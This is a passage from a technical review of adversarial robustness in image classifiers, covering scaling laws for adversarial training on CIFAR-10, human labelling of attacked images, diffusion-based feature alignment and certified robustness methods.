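None of the rows uses random selection, so the table does not show how much any rule improves on it. The clean accuracies in the entropy row match those of the guided DDIM networks in the main comparison to the hundredth of a point, so these are probably the same networks, but their robust accuracy is two to three points lower here. Ouyang and colleagues used an additional attack for this table, but Gowal and colleagues found that the same attack changed their CIFAR-10 results by at most 0.13 points, so it may not explain the difference. If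 the networks are the same, the main comparison may also combine guidance with the entropy rule, and guidance would then account for even less of the 0.3-point gain.

In the table, the choice of images matters most when there are few of them. Results differ between selection rules by almost six points with 50,000 images and by about one point with a million. Among the small sets, the images hardest under the ordinary loss gave the second-lowest clean accuracy and the lowest robust accuracy, while those hardest under the adversarial loss gave the highest clean and robust accuracy. Images that are hard for an ordinary classifier may often be mislabelled or unrealistic, whereas an image can be hard under attack just because it lies close to a decision boundary, where a robust classifier has the most to learn.

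## Scaling laws and human limits on CIFAR-10

More generated images, longer training and larger networks all raise robust accuracy, but each increase helps less than the one before. A scaling law is a formula that predicts a network's error from its size and the amount of training data. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted scaling laws for adversarial training on CIFAR-10 that also account for the quality of the generated images. They used these laws to work out how best to divide a fixed amount of computation between network size and training data. The laws predict that robust accuracy levels off near 90%. People also misclassified many of the attacked images that the researchers' best network got wrong.

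### The training runs

The study used eight WideResNets, from WRN-28-4 with 6 million parameters to WRN-82-16 with 316 million, and seven sets of generated images:

| Generator | Sampling steps | FID | Images generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDM | 5 | 35.54 | 30 million |
| EDM | 6 | 14.26 | 30 million |
| EDM | 7 | 6.79 | 100 million |
| EDM | 10 | 2.48 | 30 million |
| EDM | 20 | 1.82 | 100 million |
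| PFGM++ | 18 | 1.76 | 100 million |
| DG | 20 | 1.65 | 100 million |

PFGM++ is a physics-inspired generative model related to diffusion models. Discriminator guidance (DG) corrects a diffusion model's sampling steps using a second network trained to distinguish real images from generated ones.

Each network trained on 5, 10 or 30 million images from a set, and on 70 or 100 million from the four larger sets. These runs used only generated images, almost all of them just once, so a larger data size always meant more new images.

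Bartoldson and colleagues measured error as the TRADES loss with β = 5 on the CIFAR-10 test set, after a 40-step PGD attack.

### The fitted loss

For a network with $N$ parameters that trains on $D$ images, the main formula is

$$L=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{\zeta}}{D^{\beta}}+E\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{\epsilon}$$

with $A=6.69$, $B=9.89$, $E=0.48$, $\alpha=0.24$, $\beta=0.23$, $\zeta=-0.28$ and $\epsilon=0.16$. Here β is an exponent, not the weight in the TRADES loss.

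The model-size term $A/N^\alpha$ is the loss that a larger network would remove, and the data term is the loss that more images would remove. Doubling the number of parameters or images shrinks the corresponding term by about 15%. The last term is a floor on the loss that depends only on image quality. It rises from 0.48 for a hypothetical set with an FID of 0 to 0.56 for DG images and 0.67 for seven-step EDM images.

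Because ζ is negative, worse images make the data term smaller, but they also raise the floor. With poor images, the loss is higher overall and falls less as their number grows.

Bartoldson and colleagues first set the five basic constants using the DG runs, then held them fixed and set ζ and ε using the EDM images with 7, 10 and 20 steps. The formula closely predicted the losses for the six-step EDM and PFGM++ sets, which they had not used in the fit. The six-step set is the harder test because its FID is twice that of the worst set used in the fit, whereas the FID of the PFGM++ set lies between those of two sets used in the fit.

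The formula fits the five-step EDM images poorly, so they were excluded from the fit. Networks with fewer than 100 million parameters trained on more than 10 million good images were also excluded, because the smallest networks did worse in that range than the formula predicts. This second exclusion removes 12 of the 40 DG runs. Including such runs changed the constants only slightly, with $E$ rising from 0.48 to 0.49.

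A second formula handles all seven sets by giving the data term a minimum of its own:

$$L=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\Big(\frac{B}{D}+(Q\cdot\mathrm{FID})^{\kappa/\beta}\Big)^{\beta}+E+\epsilon\,\log(1+\mathrm{FID})$$

As $D$ grows, $B/D$ approaches zero, so the middle term approaches $(Q\cdot\mathrm{FID})^{\kappa}$. With the fitted $Q=0.007$ and $\kappa=0.6$, this limit is about 0.07 for DG images and 0.43 for five-step EDM images. Adding more poor-quality images therefore stops helping early. In this version, the basic floor $E$ is 0.52.

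### Dividing a compute budget

Computation here means FLOPs, the number of arithmetic operations in a training run. For these networks,

$$\mathrm{FLOPs}\approx 7822\,N D$$

The constant is about 6 for ordinary language-model training, where $D$ is the number of pieces of text. It is much larger here because one adversarial update takes as much compute as 27 forward passes, and because a convolution uses each parameter at many places in an image. The approximation was never off by more than 1% in over 9,000 measurements.

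The record WRN-70-16 of Wang and colleagues, with 267 million parameters, processed 100 million examples, counting repeats, which comes to about 2.1 × 10²⁰ FLOPs. A network with 79 million parameters could process about 340 million examples for the same cost. Putting both into the formula with the FID of DG images gives these losses:

| | 267 million parameters, 100 million images | 79 million parameters, 338 million images |
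|---|---|---|
| Model-size term | 0.064 | 0.085 |
| Data term | 0.109 | 0.082 |
| Floor | 0.561 | 0.561 |
| Predicted loss | 0.733 | 0.728 |
| Corresponding accuracy under PGD | 70.8% | 71.2% |

The accuracies in the last row come from a line that Bartoldson and colleagues fitted to their DG runs, accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496 × loss. The published constants are rounded, so these accuracies could be off by about a percentage point, but the difference between the columns is more reliable.

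The smaller network loses 0.021 from its size and gains 0.027 from the extra images. The WRN-82-8 of Bartoldson and colleagues is this size. It reaches 71.59% under AutoAttack, 0.9 points above the WRN-70-16, with less than a third of the computation per prediction. The 0.9-point gain is about twice what the formula predicts, probably in part because the WRN-82-8 was also trained on newer images. The result is also a useful check on the formula, because the fit excluded networks of this size trained on this much data.

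When computation is divided optimally between network size and data, size grows as FLOPs to the power of 0.48 and data as FLOPs to the power of 0.52. With ten times the computation, the network should be about 3.0 times as large and train on 3.3 times as many images. When the images are poor, adding more of them helps less, so it's better to use the computation on a larger network. A separate analysis of the lowest loss at each level of computation gave exponents of 0.56 for size and 0.43 for data with PFGM++ images, but 0.73 and 0.27 with the poorer five-step EDM images.

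Small departures from the best division of computation between network size and training images require little extra computation. Halving the network and training it on more images until it reaches the same loss takes only about 10% more. This is usually worthwhile for a network that will make many predictions, because a smaller network needs less computation for each one.

### The 73.71% network

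A WRN-94-16 with 366 million parameters set the 2024 record. It trained on 500 million examples with a batch size of 2,048 and a learning rate of 0.1. Training took about 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOPs, almost seven times as many as for the WRN-70-16.

Its generated images came from the three best sets, 100 million each. Training went through the 20-step EDM and DG sets about one and a half times and the PFGM++ set about twice. One in eight training examples was a real CIFAR-10 image, so each of the 50,000 real images appeared about 1,250 times.

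The formula predicts a loss of 0.695 for this network, or an accuracy of about 73.7%. The measured accuracy was 73.71%, but the close match is partly luck. The formula describes accuracy under PGD, which is a point higher than under AutoAttack, after training on generated images alone. This network was tested with AutoAttack, but it also trained on real images, which apparently made up for that point. Still, the run used almost six times as much computation as the largest single-generator run used to fit the formula, so the prediction held somewhat beyond the range of the fit.

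### The predicted plateau

With unlimited computation, the first two terms vanish and only the floor remains. Bartoldson and colleagues conclude that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 will level off near 90%. That figure assumes images with an FID of 0. The limits below follow from the published constants and the straight line that converts loss to accuracy:

| Formula | Image quality | Lowest possible loss | Highest accuracy under PGD |
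|---|---|---|---|
| Main | FID of 0 | 0.48 | 90% |
| Main | PFGM++ (FID of 1.76) | 0.56 | 84% |
| With a minimum for the data term | FID of 0 | 0.52 | 87% |
| With a minimum for the data term | PFGM++ (FID of 1.76) | 0.62 | 79% |

The predicted limit with the images available in 2024 is therefore 79% to 84%. The remaining percentage points depend on images of a quality that nobody has tested, and on a quality measure that works poorly for comparing different kinds of generator.

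The estimate that networks would need 10³⁰ FLOPs to match people also assumes perfect images. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that this much computation would take 25,000 of the leading AI processors of 2024 roughly 3,000 years. The best use of it would be a network of about 3 trillion parameters that processes 45 trillion images in training. Even then, the formula gives about 89%, a little below their estimate for people, so 10³⁰ FLOPs is roughly where the curve flattens rather than where it reaches the human level.

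Both numbers depend on a very long extrapolation. The single-generator runs span about three orders of magnitude of computation, from 2 × 10¹⁷ to 2.5 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, and 10³⁰ is more than nine orders of magnitude beyond that. The floor already makes up most of the loss at the top of the measured range, but no run comes close to it. Its value comes from the shape of the chosen formula, and changing that shape moved the limit by three to five points.

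The conversion from loss to accuracy is another weakness. The line fits the DG runs well ($R^2=0.98$), but their losses are all about 0.7 or more, and the 90% plateau estimate extrapolates the line to a loss of 0.48. The line would reach 100% accuracy at a loss of 0.34, so it must bend somewhere. If it starts to flatten before the loss falls to 0.48, the plateau is below 90%.

The general conclusion is better supported than the number. Within the measured range, each tenfold increase in computation adds only a few points, and this gain shrinks as the network improves.

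### Attacked images that people misread

A limit below 100% could mean that networks will always miss something people can see, or that some attacked images no longer show what their label says. To find out, Bartoldson and colleagues saved the 2,629 test images that AutoAttack had changed so that the 73.71% network misclassified them. Three members of the research team and GPT-4, an OpenAI language model that also accepts images, sorted each image into one of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and marked their confidence as low or high. The three people also labelled the unmodified versions.

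On average, the three people classified about 1,675 of the attacked images correctly, or 64%. GPT-4 classified 1,160 correctly, or 44%. Adding the 7,371 images that the network had classified correctly gives 9,046 of 10,000, an estimated human accuracy of 90.46%. The same calculation for GPT-4 gives 85.31%.

Some of the human errors don't come from the attack. Human accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked images than on the unmodified ones. If that figure is in percentage points, people also got about 11% of the unmodified images wrong, and the same calculation without an attack would give about 97%. CIFAR-10 images are tiny, and the ones that fool a good network tend to be hard even before the attack.

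The study calls an attacked image invalid if it no longer clearly shows an object of its labelled class. In practice, an image counted as valid if at least two of the four raters classified it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. Of the 2,629 images, 727 were invalid. In 39% of those, the network and most of the raters made the same wrong choice. One attacked horse, for instance, looks like a dog. The other invalid images are too warped or blurred to recognise.

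The robust accuracy benchmark assumes that a change of 8/255 never alters what an image shows, so a classifier that saw a dog in the altered horse, as people do, would be marked wrong. A classifier that agreed with people on all 727 images would score at most 92.7%. Bartoldson and colleagues propose dropping these images from the test, which raises their network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%. But they only examined images that their own network got wrong, so the revised test can only raise that network's score. Attacks on another network would produce different images and probably a different list of images to drop.

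The 90.46% is an upper bound on how well the three raters would do under attack. It includes as correct all 7,371 images that the network got right, which the raters never saw. More importantly, AutoAttack altered the images to fool the network, and an attack designed around a person's perception would presumably fool that person more often. The figure is an average of three individuals, so a majority vote or more practised raters might do better on the same images.

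The human estimate comes from only three raters, all from the team that ran the study, and they knew that the images had been attacked. Anyone can see from the examples that some images are invalid, but the share is much less certain. The close match between the 90% plateau and the 90.46% human estimate is weaker support for either than it seems, because the plateau would be 87% with a different formula and the human estimate would change with different raters.

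*Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) had already shown that attacks on networks can affect people. Most participants made more errors on attacked images, but they saw each one only briefly. Bartoldson and colleagues' raters labelled images at home at their own pace. They were still fooled, probably because the attacked network was robust. Small meaningless patterns don't work against such a network, so the attack has to change edges, colours and textures that people also use.

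### Other scaling studies

Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, trained 320 CIFAR-10 classifiers with different network sizes, losses and numbers of attack steps, some with a million DDPM images and some without. They sorted the runs into 19 levels of computation and fitted a curve to the best robust accuracy at each level. In the fit, this accuracy grew in proportion to FLOPs to the power of 0.01 ($R^2$ = 0.76), so ten times the computation multiplies it by only 1.023, which would add 1.4 points to a network at 60%.

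This agrees with Bartoldson and colleagues that computation alone is an inefficient way to gain robustness, but the exponent is a poor guide to what better data can do. At that rate, going from 60% to 70% would take tens of thousands of times more computation, even allowing for the rounding of the exponent. Wang and colleagues passed 70% with the same WRN-70-16 architecture and five times as many epochs as Debenedetti and colleagues' longest runs, using 50 million EDM images instead of a million from DDPM. Debenedetti and colleagues also found that accuracy grew faster with computation when training included generated images, and that network size then mattered more and the choice of loss less.

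Their runs also fell short of published results. Gowal and colleagues reported 63.58% for one network, but the closest copy of it in these runs reached 59.92%, and careful checks of the code and settings did not close the gap. The curve from these runs therefore describes a somewhat weaker procedure. It also has no built-in floor, so it cannot be used to confirm or rule out a plateau.

In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested 36 existing ImageNet classifiers, trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion images, with coloured masks, changed backgrounds, artistic styles and ordinary corruptions. Attacks succeeded 3.2 percentage points less often for every tenfold increase in training data, and 13.4 points less often for every tenfold increase in network size. But large networks usually have large training sets. When Zimmerli and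 colleagues fitted both effects together, a tenfold increase in data lowered the attack success rate by only 0.5 points, while a tenfold increase in size lowered it by 12.5.

As with generated images, quality could matter more than quantity. The most robust classifier, DINOv2-G, had learned from 142 million carefully selected images and slightly outperformed classifiers trained on about 155 times as many. The study does not test the CIFAR-10 plateau, since its attacks have no ℓ∞ limit and nearly all the classifiers had ordinary training. It does show that not every attack produces invalid images. Six people stayed above 93% accuracy even under the heaviest version of one mask, which left the objects recognisable.

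Two later results on CIFAR-10 exceed 73.71% without a larger WideResNet. The ViT-L/2 of Wu and colleagues reached 74.97%, even though each of its 50 million generated images was used about eight times in training. The main formula gives about 73.1% for a network with the same number of parameters and training examples, and images of 20-step EDM quality. The formula's constants evidently depend on the architecture, so the predicted limit may too.

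*MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) changed the 73.71% network without retraining it. Before each activation function, the method replaces every value close to its channel's average with that average. The rationale is that small variations around the average carry little information but can be exploited by an attacker. Accuracy under AutoAttack rose to 75.28%. By the scaling formula, the same gain would take roughly four times the training computation.

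There is reason to doubt that gain, however, because the replacement step has zero gradient wherever it acts, which deprives gradient-based attacks of information. An attack tailored to this step might remove some or all of the improvement. The original network still ranks first on the May 2026 RobustBench list, which includes networks modified after training.

Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, also derive a ceiling, but from the ambiguity of the images. No classifier can always be right about ambiguous images, such as an animal seen from behind that looks like a cat but may be a dog. Requiring the same answer for every nearby image makes the classes overlap more, so more images become ambiguous. Zhang and Sun estimate that provable robustness on CIFAR-10 cannot exceed 67.49%. This ceiling falls as the permitted change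 to the image grows, and it depends on estimates of how the classes overlap, so it isn't directly comparable with the 90%. It does support the idea that the task, and not only the network, can limit robustness.

### How far robust networks are from human perception

Most of the remaining errors are on valid images, so the best networks are not yet close to human perception. Even by Bartoldson and colleagues' count, 1,902 of the 2,629 images that fooled their network were still valid.

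In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) compared networks with people in another way. For each of 18 CIFAR-10 networks, including the 73.71% one, they repeatedly started from random noise and adjusted it until the network was at least 90% confident that it showed a given class. They then measured in how many independent directions the resulting images varied. For an ordinary network, the images varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible directions, which means that it confidently classifies an enormous range of images as cats. Real photographs of one class varied in about 10 directions.

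More robust networks accepted a narrower range of images, but even the most robust had about 250 directions. Most of their images still looked like noise, apart from a few recognisable horses, dogs and deer. These networks are typically only 60% to 70% confident about real test images, so the 90% threshold is strict and the method examines unusual inputs. But those inputs show that a network can withstand most small changes to photographs and still classify images as cats that no person would.

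A larger study of people supports the same conclusion. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, used BigGAN to create 1,008 images on which two robust ImageNet classifiers confidently disagreed, and asked 60 people which of the two classes each image showed. The four targeted classifiers matched people's answers about half the time, which is chance level, while the majority answer of other people matched them about 86% of the time. Another 17 robust classifiers, which were not used to make the images, agreed with a person 67.3% of the time on average, compared with 81.3% between two people.

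Reznik and colleagues selected images on which robust classifiers disagreed, so the gap on ordinary photographs is smaller than these percentages suggest. The images also come from a generator rather than from small changes to real pictures, so the results are not direct evidence about a 90% limit under AutoAttack. But people mostly agreed on what the images showed, so ambiguity cannot explain the classifiers' errors as it explains some errors on CIFAR-10.

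## What generated images change inside the classifier

A WRN-28-10 reduces each image to 640 numbers, called features, which a final linear layer converts into class scores. Huang and colleagues found that networks trained with generated images had somewhat simpler features, by two measures, than networks trained without them. They also used a diffusion model to improve a classifier without any extra images, which helps show where the benefit of generated images comes from.

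### Classification dimension

The features of different images vary more in some directions than in others. Principal component analysis ranks these directions, starting with the one of greatest variation. Feng, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *Rank Diminishing in Deep Neural Networks*, defined a network's classification dimension as the number of leading components that the final layer needs to classify almost as well as before:

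$$\min\{k:\ \mathrm{acc}(P_kF)\ \ge\ (1-\epsilon)\,\mathrm{acc}(F)\}$$

Here $F$ is the features, $P_k$ keeps only their first $k$ components, and acc is the resulting accuracy. Feng and colleagues set ε to 0.05 and found that an ImageNet ResNet-50 needs 131 of its 2,048 dimensions. Huang and colleagues set ε to 0.01, so the components must preserve 99% of clean accuracy.

To find the robust dimension, Huang and colleagues computed the components from clean images, projected the features of attacked images onto the first $k$, and recorded the $k$ with the highest robust accuracy. As $k$ grows, clean accuracy rises to its full value, but robust accuracy rises and then falls. They suggest that attacks work disproportionately through the minor components. If they attacked the full network, as their description implies, part of the fall may occur only because the attack was not designed for a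 projected network.

For WRN-28-10s on CIFAR-10, adding generated images lowered the classification dimension from 14 to 11 and raised the robust dimension from 9 to 11. The choice among ten classes depends only on the differences between ten scores, so nine directions always contain everything the final layer uses. These directions need not be the leading components, but a dimension of 11 means that the leading components nearly cover them. *On the Relationship Between Representation Geometry and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reports that other networks also need few components, with three architectures keeping their accuracy with 14 to 16.

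Huang and colleagues conclude that generated images concentrate the information about classes in fewer components, but the robust dimension increased. Possibly, without generated images, components 10 to 14 help on clean images but do harm under attack, whereas with generated images the same 11 components help in both cases. However, the study does not report how much these numbers vary between runs, and a shift of two or three components could easily be chance.

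Even if the shift is real, it is only correlated with robustness. Changing the training images changed both the dimension and the robust accuracy, but the experiment did not test whether changing the dimension alone would affect robustness.

### Sparse autoencoders

The second measure comes from research on superposition. A network may represent more properties of an image, such as a curve or a patch of fur, than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. The overlap causes little trouble on ordinary images, where few of the properties occur together, but an attacker can change many overlapping properties slightly so that the effects add up. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) found that small artificial networks became more vulnerable as they represented more properties per dimension, but did not determine how much this matters in practice.

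Nobody can count the properties in a real network directly, so Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, used sparse autoencoders to study superposition indirectly. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns a large dictionary of directions and rebuilds each feature vector from a few of them. With more superposition, the dictionary must cover more properties, and more of them are active in each image, so the reconstruction should be worse. Gorton and Lewis tested ImageNet ResNet-18s trained against attacks of different sizes and found lower reconstruction error in the more robust networks.

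Huang and colleagues applied the test to vision transformers trained on ImageNet. Their dictionaries had eight times as many entries as the features had dimensions, and the autoencoder could use only 8, 16 or 32 entries per image. Reconstruction error was lower for the network trained with generated images, and they found a similar pattern on CIFAR-10. They take this to mean that the network's features are easier to disentangle, or separate into distinct parts.

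The lower error may simply result from greater robustness. Generated images made the ImageNet transformer more robust, and Gorton and Lewis had already found lower error in more robust networks trained without generated images. Comparing equally robust networks trained with and without generated images would show whether the images have an effect of their own.

Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, proposes a mechanism for the link between robustness and reduced superposition. In a toy network with 100 inputs and 20 hidden units, 30 inputs carried strong signals and 70 carried weak ones. Adversarial training dropped exactly the 70 weak inputs, which left fewer to overlap. This clean split is not surprising, since the strong signals were 30 times the size of the weak ones, and real features may not divide as neatly. Generated images might help a classifier drop more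 of its fragile features, but the toy experiment did not use generated images.

### Aligning the classifier with a diffusion model

A diffusion model also computes features while it removes noise. Huang and colleagues compared the features of robust CIFAR-10 classifiers from RobustBench with those of the diffusion model EDM, and found that more robust classifiers tended to have features more similar to EDM's. The correlation is weak and has several possible causes. For example, many of the most robust classifiers were trained on EDM images, and they are also more accurate on clean images.

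They therefore intervened on the features directly, with a method called diffusion representation alignment. It adds four steps to adversarial training:

1. Add a little noise to the clean image and pass it, with its class label, through a frozen diffusion model. On CIFAR, the model is the same EDM that produced the generated images.
2. Take the output of the block at the narrowest point of the diffusion network and average it over all positions in the image. This gives the target features $h^{\mathrm{DR}}$.
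3. Pass the attacked version of the image through the classifier, and convert its features $h^{\mathrm{CLS}}$ to the format of the target with a small three-layer network $g$.
4. Reward similarity between the two sets of features in the training loss:

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\mathrm{AT}}-\lambda\,\cos\!\big(g(h^{\mathrm{CLS}}_{\hat x}),\ h^{\mathrm{DR}}_{x_t,t,y}\big)$$

Here $\mathcal L_{\mathrm{AT}}$ is the usual adversarial loss, $\hat x$ is the attacked image, $x_t$ is the noisy image, $t$ is the noise level, $y$ is the label, and λ is 1.2. The cosine is 1 when the two feature vectors point the same way. The extra term also favours features that stay stable under attack, because the classifier receives the attacked image and the diffusion model does not.

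The noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, or about 13 brightness levels if pixel values run from −1 to 1, as is usual for EDM. Huang and colleagues chose a level at which a linear classifier could predict the class well from the diffusion features. Levels from 0.05 to 0.5 all gave robust accuracies between 63.9% and 64.3% in the one-million-image setting, so the exact value matters little. Alignment makes CIFAR training about 4% slower but doesn't slow the classifier at test time, when it runs without the diffusion model.

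These are the robust accuracies on CIFAR-10. The ± figures are standard deviations over three runs.

| Classifier | Generated images | Without alignment | With alignment | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-34-10 | None | 55.27% | 57.71% ± 0.20 | 2.44 |
| WRN-28-10 | 1 million | 63.35% | 64.09% ± 0.04 | 0.74 |
| WRN-28-10 | 20 million | 67.31% | 67.86% ± 0.03 | 0.55 |
| ViT-B/2 | 20 million | 66.41% | 67.68% ± 0.06 | 1.27 |
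| ViT-B/2 | 50 million | 71.31% | 72.03% ± 0.18 | 0.72 |

Clean accuracy rose too, by 4.6 points without generated images and by 0.7 to 1.2 points with them. Most of the figures without alignment come from earlier papers or released networks, so small differences in training may account for some of the smaller gains.

The ImageNet comparison is cleaner because every combination was run more than once. For ConvNeXt-B, generated images alone added 4.94 points of robust accuracy, alignment alone added 2.37, and the two together added 7.02. For ViT-B/16, the gains were 3.26, 1.33 and 3.91 points. The combined gains are only a little below the sums of the separate gains, so alignment and generated images mostly improve the classifier in different ways.

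The feature measurements support the same conclusion. Without generated images, alignment raised the classification dimension from 14 to 42 and the robust dimension from 9 to 22. With generated images, it raised the classification dimension from 11 to 15 and the robust dimension from 11 to 23. Alignment thus makes a classifier more robust while spreading its class information over more components, so a low dimension is not necessary for robustness. Alignment also lowered the reconstruction error of the sparse autoencoders, so the lower error does not depend on concentrating class information in fewer components.

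Huang and colleagues also found that, with alignment, the dictionary entries that the autoencoder used for each CIFAR-10 image pointed in more distinct directions. This was true even of the two most similar entries. Generated images had no comparable effect.

### Extra images or knowledge in the diffusion model

The WRN-34-10 gained 2.44 points from a diffusion model trained on the same 50,000 photographs, without training on any generated images itself. The diffusion model had evidently learned something useful from the photographs that adversarial training had not, as the theory of Xing and colleagues would predict. But the modified loss of Cui and colleagues came within 0.56 points of this result, reaching 57.15% with the same architecture and no diffusion model. Alignment has a clearer advantage in clean accuracy, at 89.18% against 85.31%.

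Several controls test what the target features need to contain. In the most informative one, Huang and colleagues trained the same encoder architecture on the same noisy images, but to classify them instead of removing the noise. The resulting features predicted the class about as well as the diffusion features did. However, a WRN-28-10 trained with a million generated images and aligned to these features reached a robust accuracy of only 62.62%, compared with 64.09% when aligned to diffusion features and 63.35% without alignment. Aligning to the classification features also made the classifier more sensitive to fine detail, while aligning to diffusion features made it less sensitive overall. This is good evidence that learning to generate images matters, and that neither the architecture nor the noise explains the gain.

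Features from Stable Diffusion 1.5 helped less than features from the EDM trained only on CIFAR-10, even though Stable Diffusion was trained on a vast collection of web images. They gave 63.60%, which is above the result without alignment but below the EDM's 64.09%.

On ImageNet, training collapsed within a few epochs when Huang and colleagues used features from the general-purpose vision models DINOv3, MAE or CLIP as targets, even with λ reduced to 0.1. They suspect that these models lack features that stay stable in noisy images. The failure could also be technical, because the ImageNet diffusion features worked well only after the researchers suppressed two channels with abnormally large values.

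Using the diffusion model as the classifier was less effective than copying its features. When the diffusion encoder was adversarially trained with a classification layer on top and no generated images, it reached 55.76%, about two points below the aligned WRN-34-10.

The interventions suggest that the diffusion model's features help on their own, but that most of the gain requires generated images. Alignment without generated images adds about 2.4 points on CIFAR-10, while a million generated images add six to nine. A better way of transferring the features might narrow that gap.

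The distinction is not sharp, because a generated image also passes on what the diffusion model has learned. Extra examples from a poor generator such as BigGAN help much less. Kua and Song derive a bound for ordinary training that weighs the benefit of a larger training set against the harm from differences between generated and real images.

### Whether generated images help because they are easy

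The idea that generated images are easier to classify than real ones comes from *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* (Hu, Leino and colleagues, 2023). Huang and colleagues link this idea to the lower classification dimension. Hu and colleagues trained networks whose outputs can provably change only by a limited amount when the input changes. Such networks have trouble fitting even their training images. Hu and colleagues argue that the networks waste capacity memorising outliers and photographs near a class boundary, and that easy generated images make these a smaller part of training.

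As evidence that generated images help because they are easy to learn, Hu and colleagues report that accuracy on the training images rose faster when those images were generated. At an ℓ2 limit of 36/255, provable accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 69.2% with only real images, 75.4% with only generated images, and 78.1% with three generated images for every real one. These results show that generated images help, but not that they help because they are easy. Hu and colleagues had also removed the 20% of generated images with the lowest confidence from an ordinary classifier, and this filtering itself makes the remaining set easier.

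*Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models* (2023) supports a different explanation, that the networks lacked training examples. It found the largest gains in networks with the largest gap between training and test accuracy, and generated images closed most of that gap. This pattern is also closer to ordinary adversarial training, where a WRN-28-10 trained without generated images fits its training set almost perfectly.

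The best test of the effect of difficulty uses only real photographs. In *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) ranked the CIFAR-10 training images by how often a network misclassified them during training, then removed either the hardest or the easiest 10,000. They measured robust accuracy with Adaptive Auto Attack, which is a different attack from AutoAttack.

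| Training images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All 50,000 | 87.19% | 51.80% |
| Without the 10,000 hardest | 84.70% | 53.36% |
| Without the 10,000 easiest | 87.27% | 49.71% |

Hard images reduce robustness. When Lee and colleagues used only the 10,000 hardest images for adversarial training, robust accuracy was 8.68%, which is worse than guessing. With the 10,000 easiest images, it was 39.56%. They also found that robust overfitting began just as the network started to fit the hard images. *The Easy Path to Robustness* (2025) illustrates a possible reason with a two-dimensional example, in which hard points bend the decision boundary and bring it closer to easy points.

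Generated images could reduce this harm by diluting the hardest photographs, but dilution is unlikely to explain most of the benefit. If 30% of each batch is real, the hardest fifth of the photographs makes up only 6% of the batch. Removing those photographs altogether added just 1.56 points, a small part of the gain from a million generated images. Removal also lowered clean accuracy, whereas EDM images raise it. Dilution may lower clean accuracy less than removal does, because it keeps some of the hard photographs in training.

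Other work finds hard images more useful. *Scaling Adversarial Training via Data Selection* (2025) saves computation by attacking mainly images near the decision boundary, which it argues contribute most to robustness. For ordinary training, *Do We Need All the Synthetic Data?* (2025) recommends generating new versions of images whose features a network learns slowly. It found that repeating the original images instead amplifies their noise and harms accuracy. The effect probably depends on why an image is hard, as with the selection rules of Ouyang and colleagues.

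## Certified guarantees, other attacks and natural corruptions

The benchmark results come from AutoAttack, under the same threat model that the classifiers were trained against. A classifier could do well on that test and still fail under a stronger attack, a perturbation in a different norm or ordinary blur. Generated images raise certified accuracy, which is mathematically proven, by two to twelve points in most experiments. They help less reliably against attacks in another norm, and they do little on their own against natural corruptions.

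### What a certificate proves

AutoAttack searches for adversarial examples, but its failure to find one does not prove that none exists. A certificate is a proof that no change to an image within a stated radius alters the classifier's prediction, so it also holds against future attacks. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly and whose proven radius is at least as large as the chosen limit. It is a lower bound on the true robust accuracy, while accuracy under AutoAttack is an upper bound.

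In *Lipschitz Thinking*, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out that a certificate shows that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. A classifier that confidently mistakes a dog for a cat can have a valid certificate for that prediction. They also note that an adversarially trained network may withstand every permitted change to an image even if nobody can prove it. Exact verification takes far too much computation for networks of useful size, so researchers who want certificates use classifiers designed to make the proof easy.

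### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing can turn any classifier into a certifiable one. It adds Gaussian noise to many copies of the input, classifies each copy and returns the most common answer. Moving the input slightly barely changes the distribution of noisy copies, so a clear majority cannot flip. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that the answer is stable within an ℓ2 radius of

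$$r=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise, $p$ is a lower bound on the winning class's share of the vote, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With $\sigma=0.25$ and $p=0.99$, the radius is 0.58. Because $p$ comes from a finite sample, each certificate has a small chance of being wrong, which Hu and colleagues put at 0.1% in the usual setup. The many noisy copies also make prediction slow, and most papers test only 1% of the ImageNet validation images for this reason.

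Sehwag and colleagues trained a WRN-28-10 for smoothing with 10 million DDPM images. The loss resembles TRADES, but its second term compares predictions for a clean image and the same image with random noise added, so training involves no attack. They certified CIFAR-10 classifiers at an ℓ2 radius of 110/255. This radius covers every ℓ∞ change of up to about 2/255, which is a quarter of the usual ℓ∞ limit.

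| Extra images | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.9% | 58.6% |
| 500,000 real web images | 80.7% | 63.8% |
| 10 million generated images | 80.4% | 66.2% |

Generated images added 7.6 points of certified accuracy but only 2.5 points of clean accuracy, so most of the gain comes from more stable predictions. They also beat the web images by 2.4 points, although there were 20 times as many generated images as web images.

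A diffusion model can also help with certification at test time. *DensePure* (2022), for example, uses one to denoise each input several times and takes a majority vote on the results.

### Networks with a limit on their sensitivity

A second family of methods limits how strongly the network can react to its input. A network has Lipschitz constant $L$ if a change of length $d$ in the input never moves its vector of class scores by more than $Ld$. The difference between two scores can then change by at most $\sqrt2\,Ld$, which gives the certified radius

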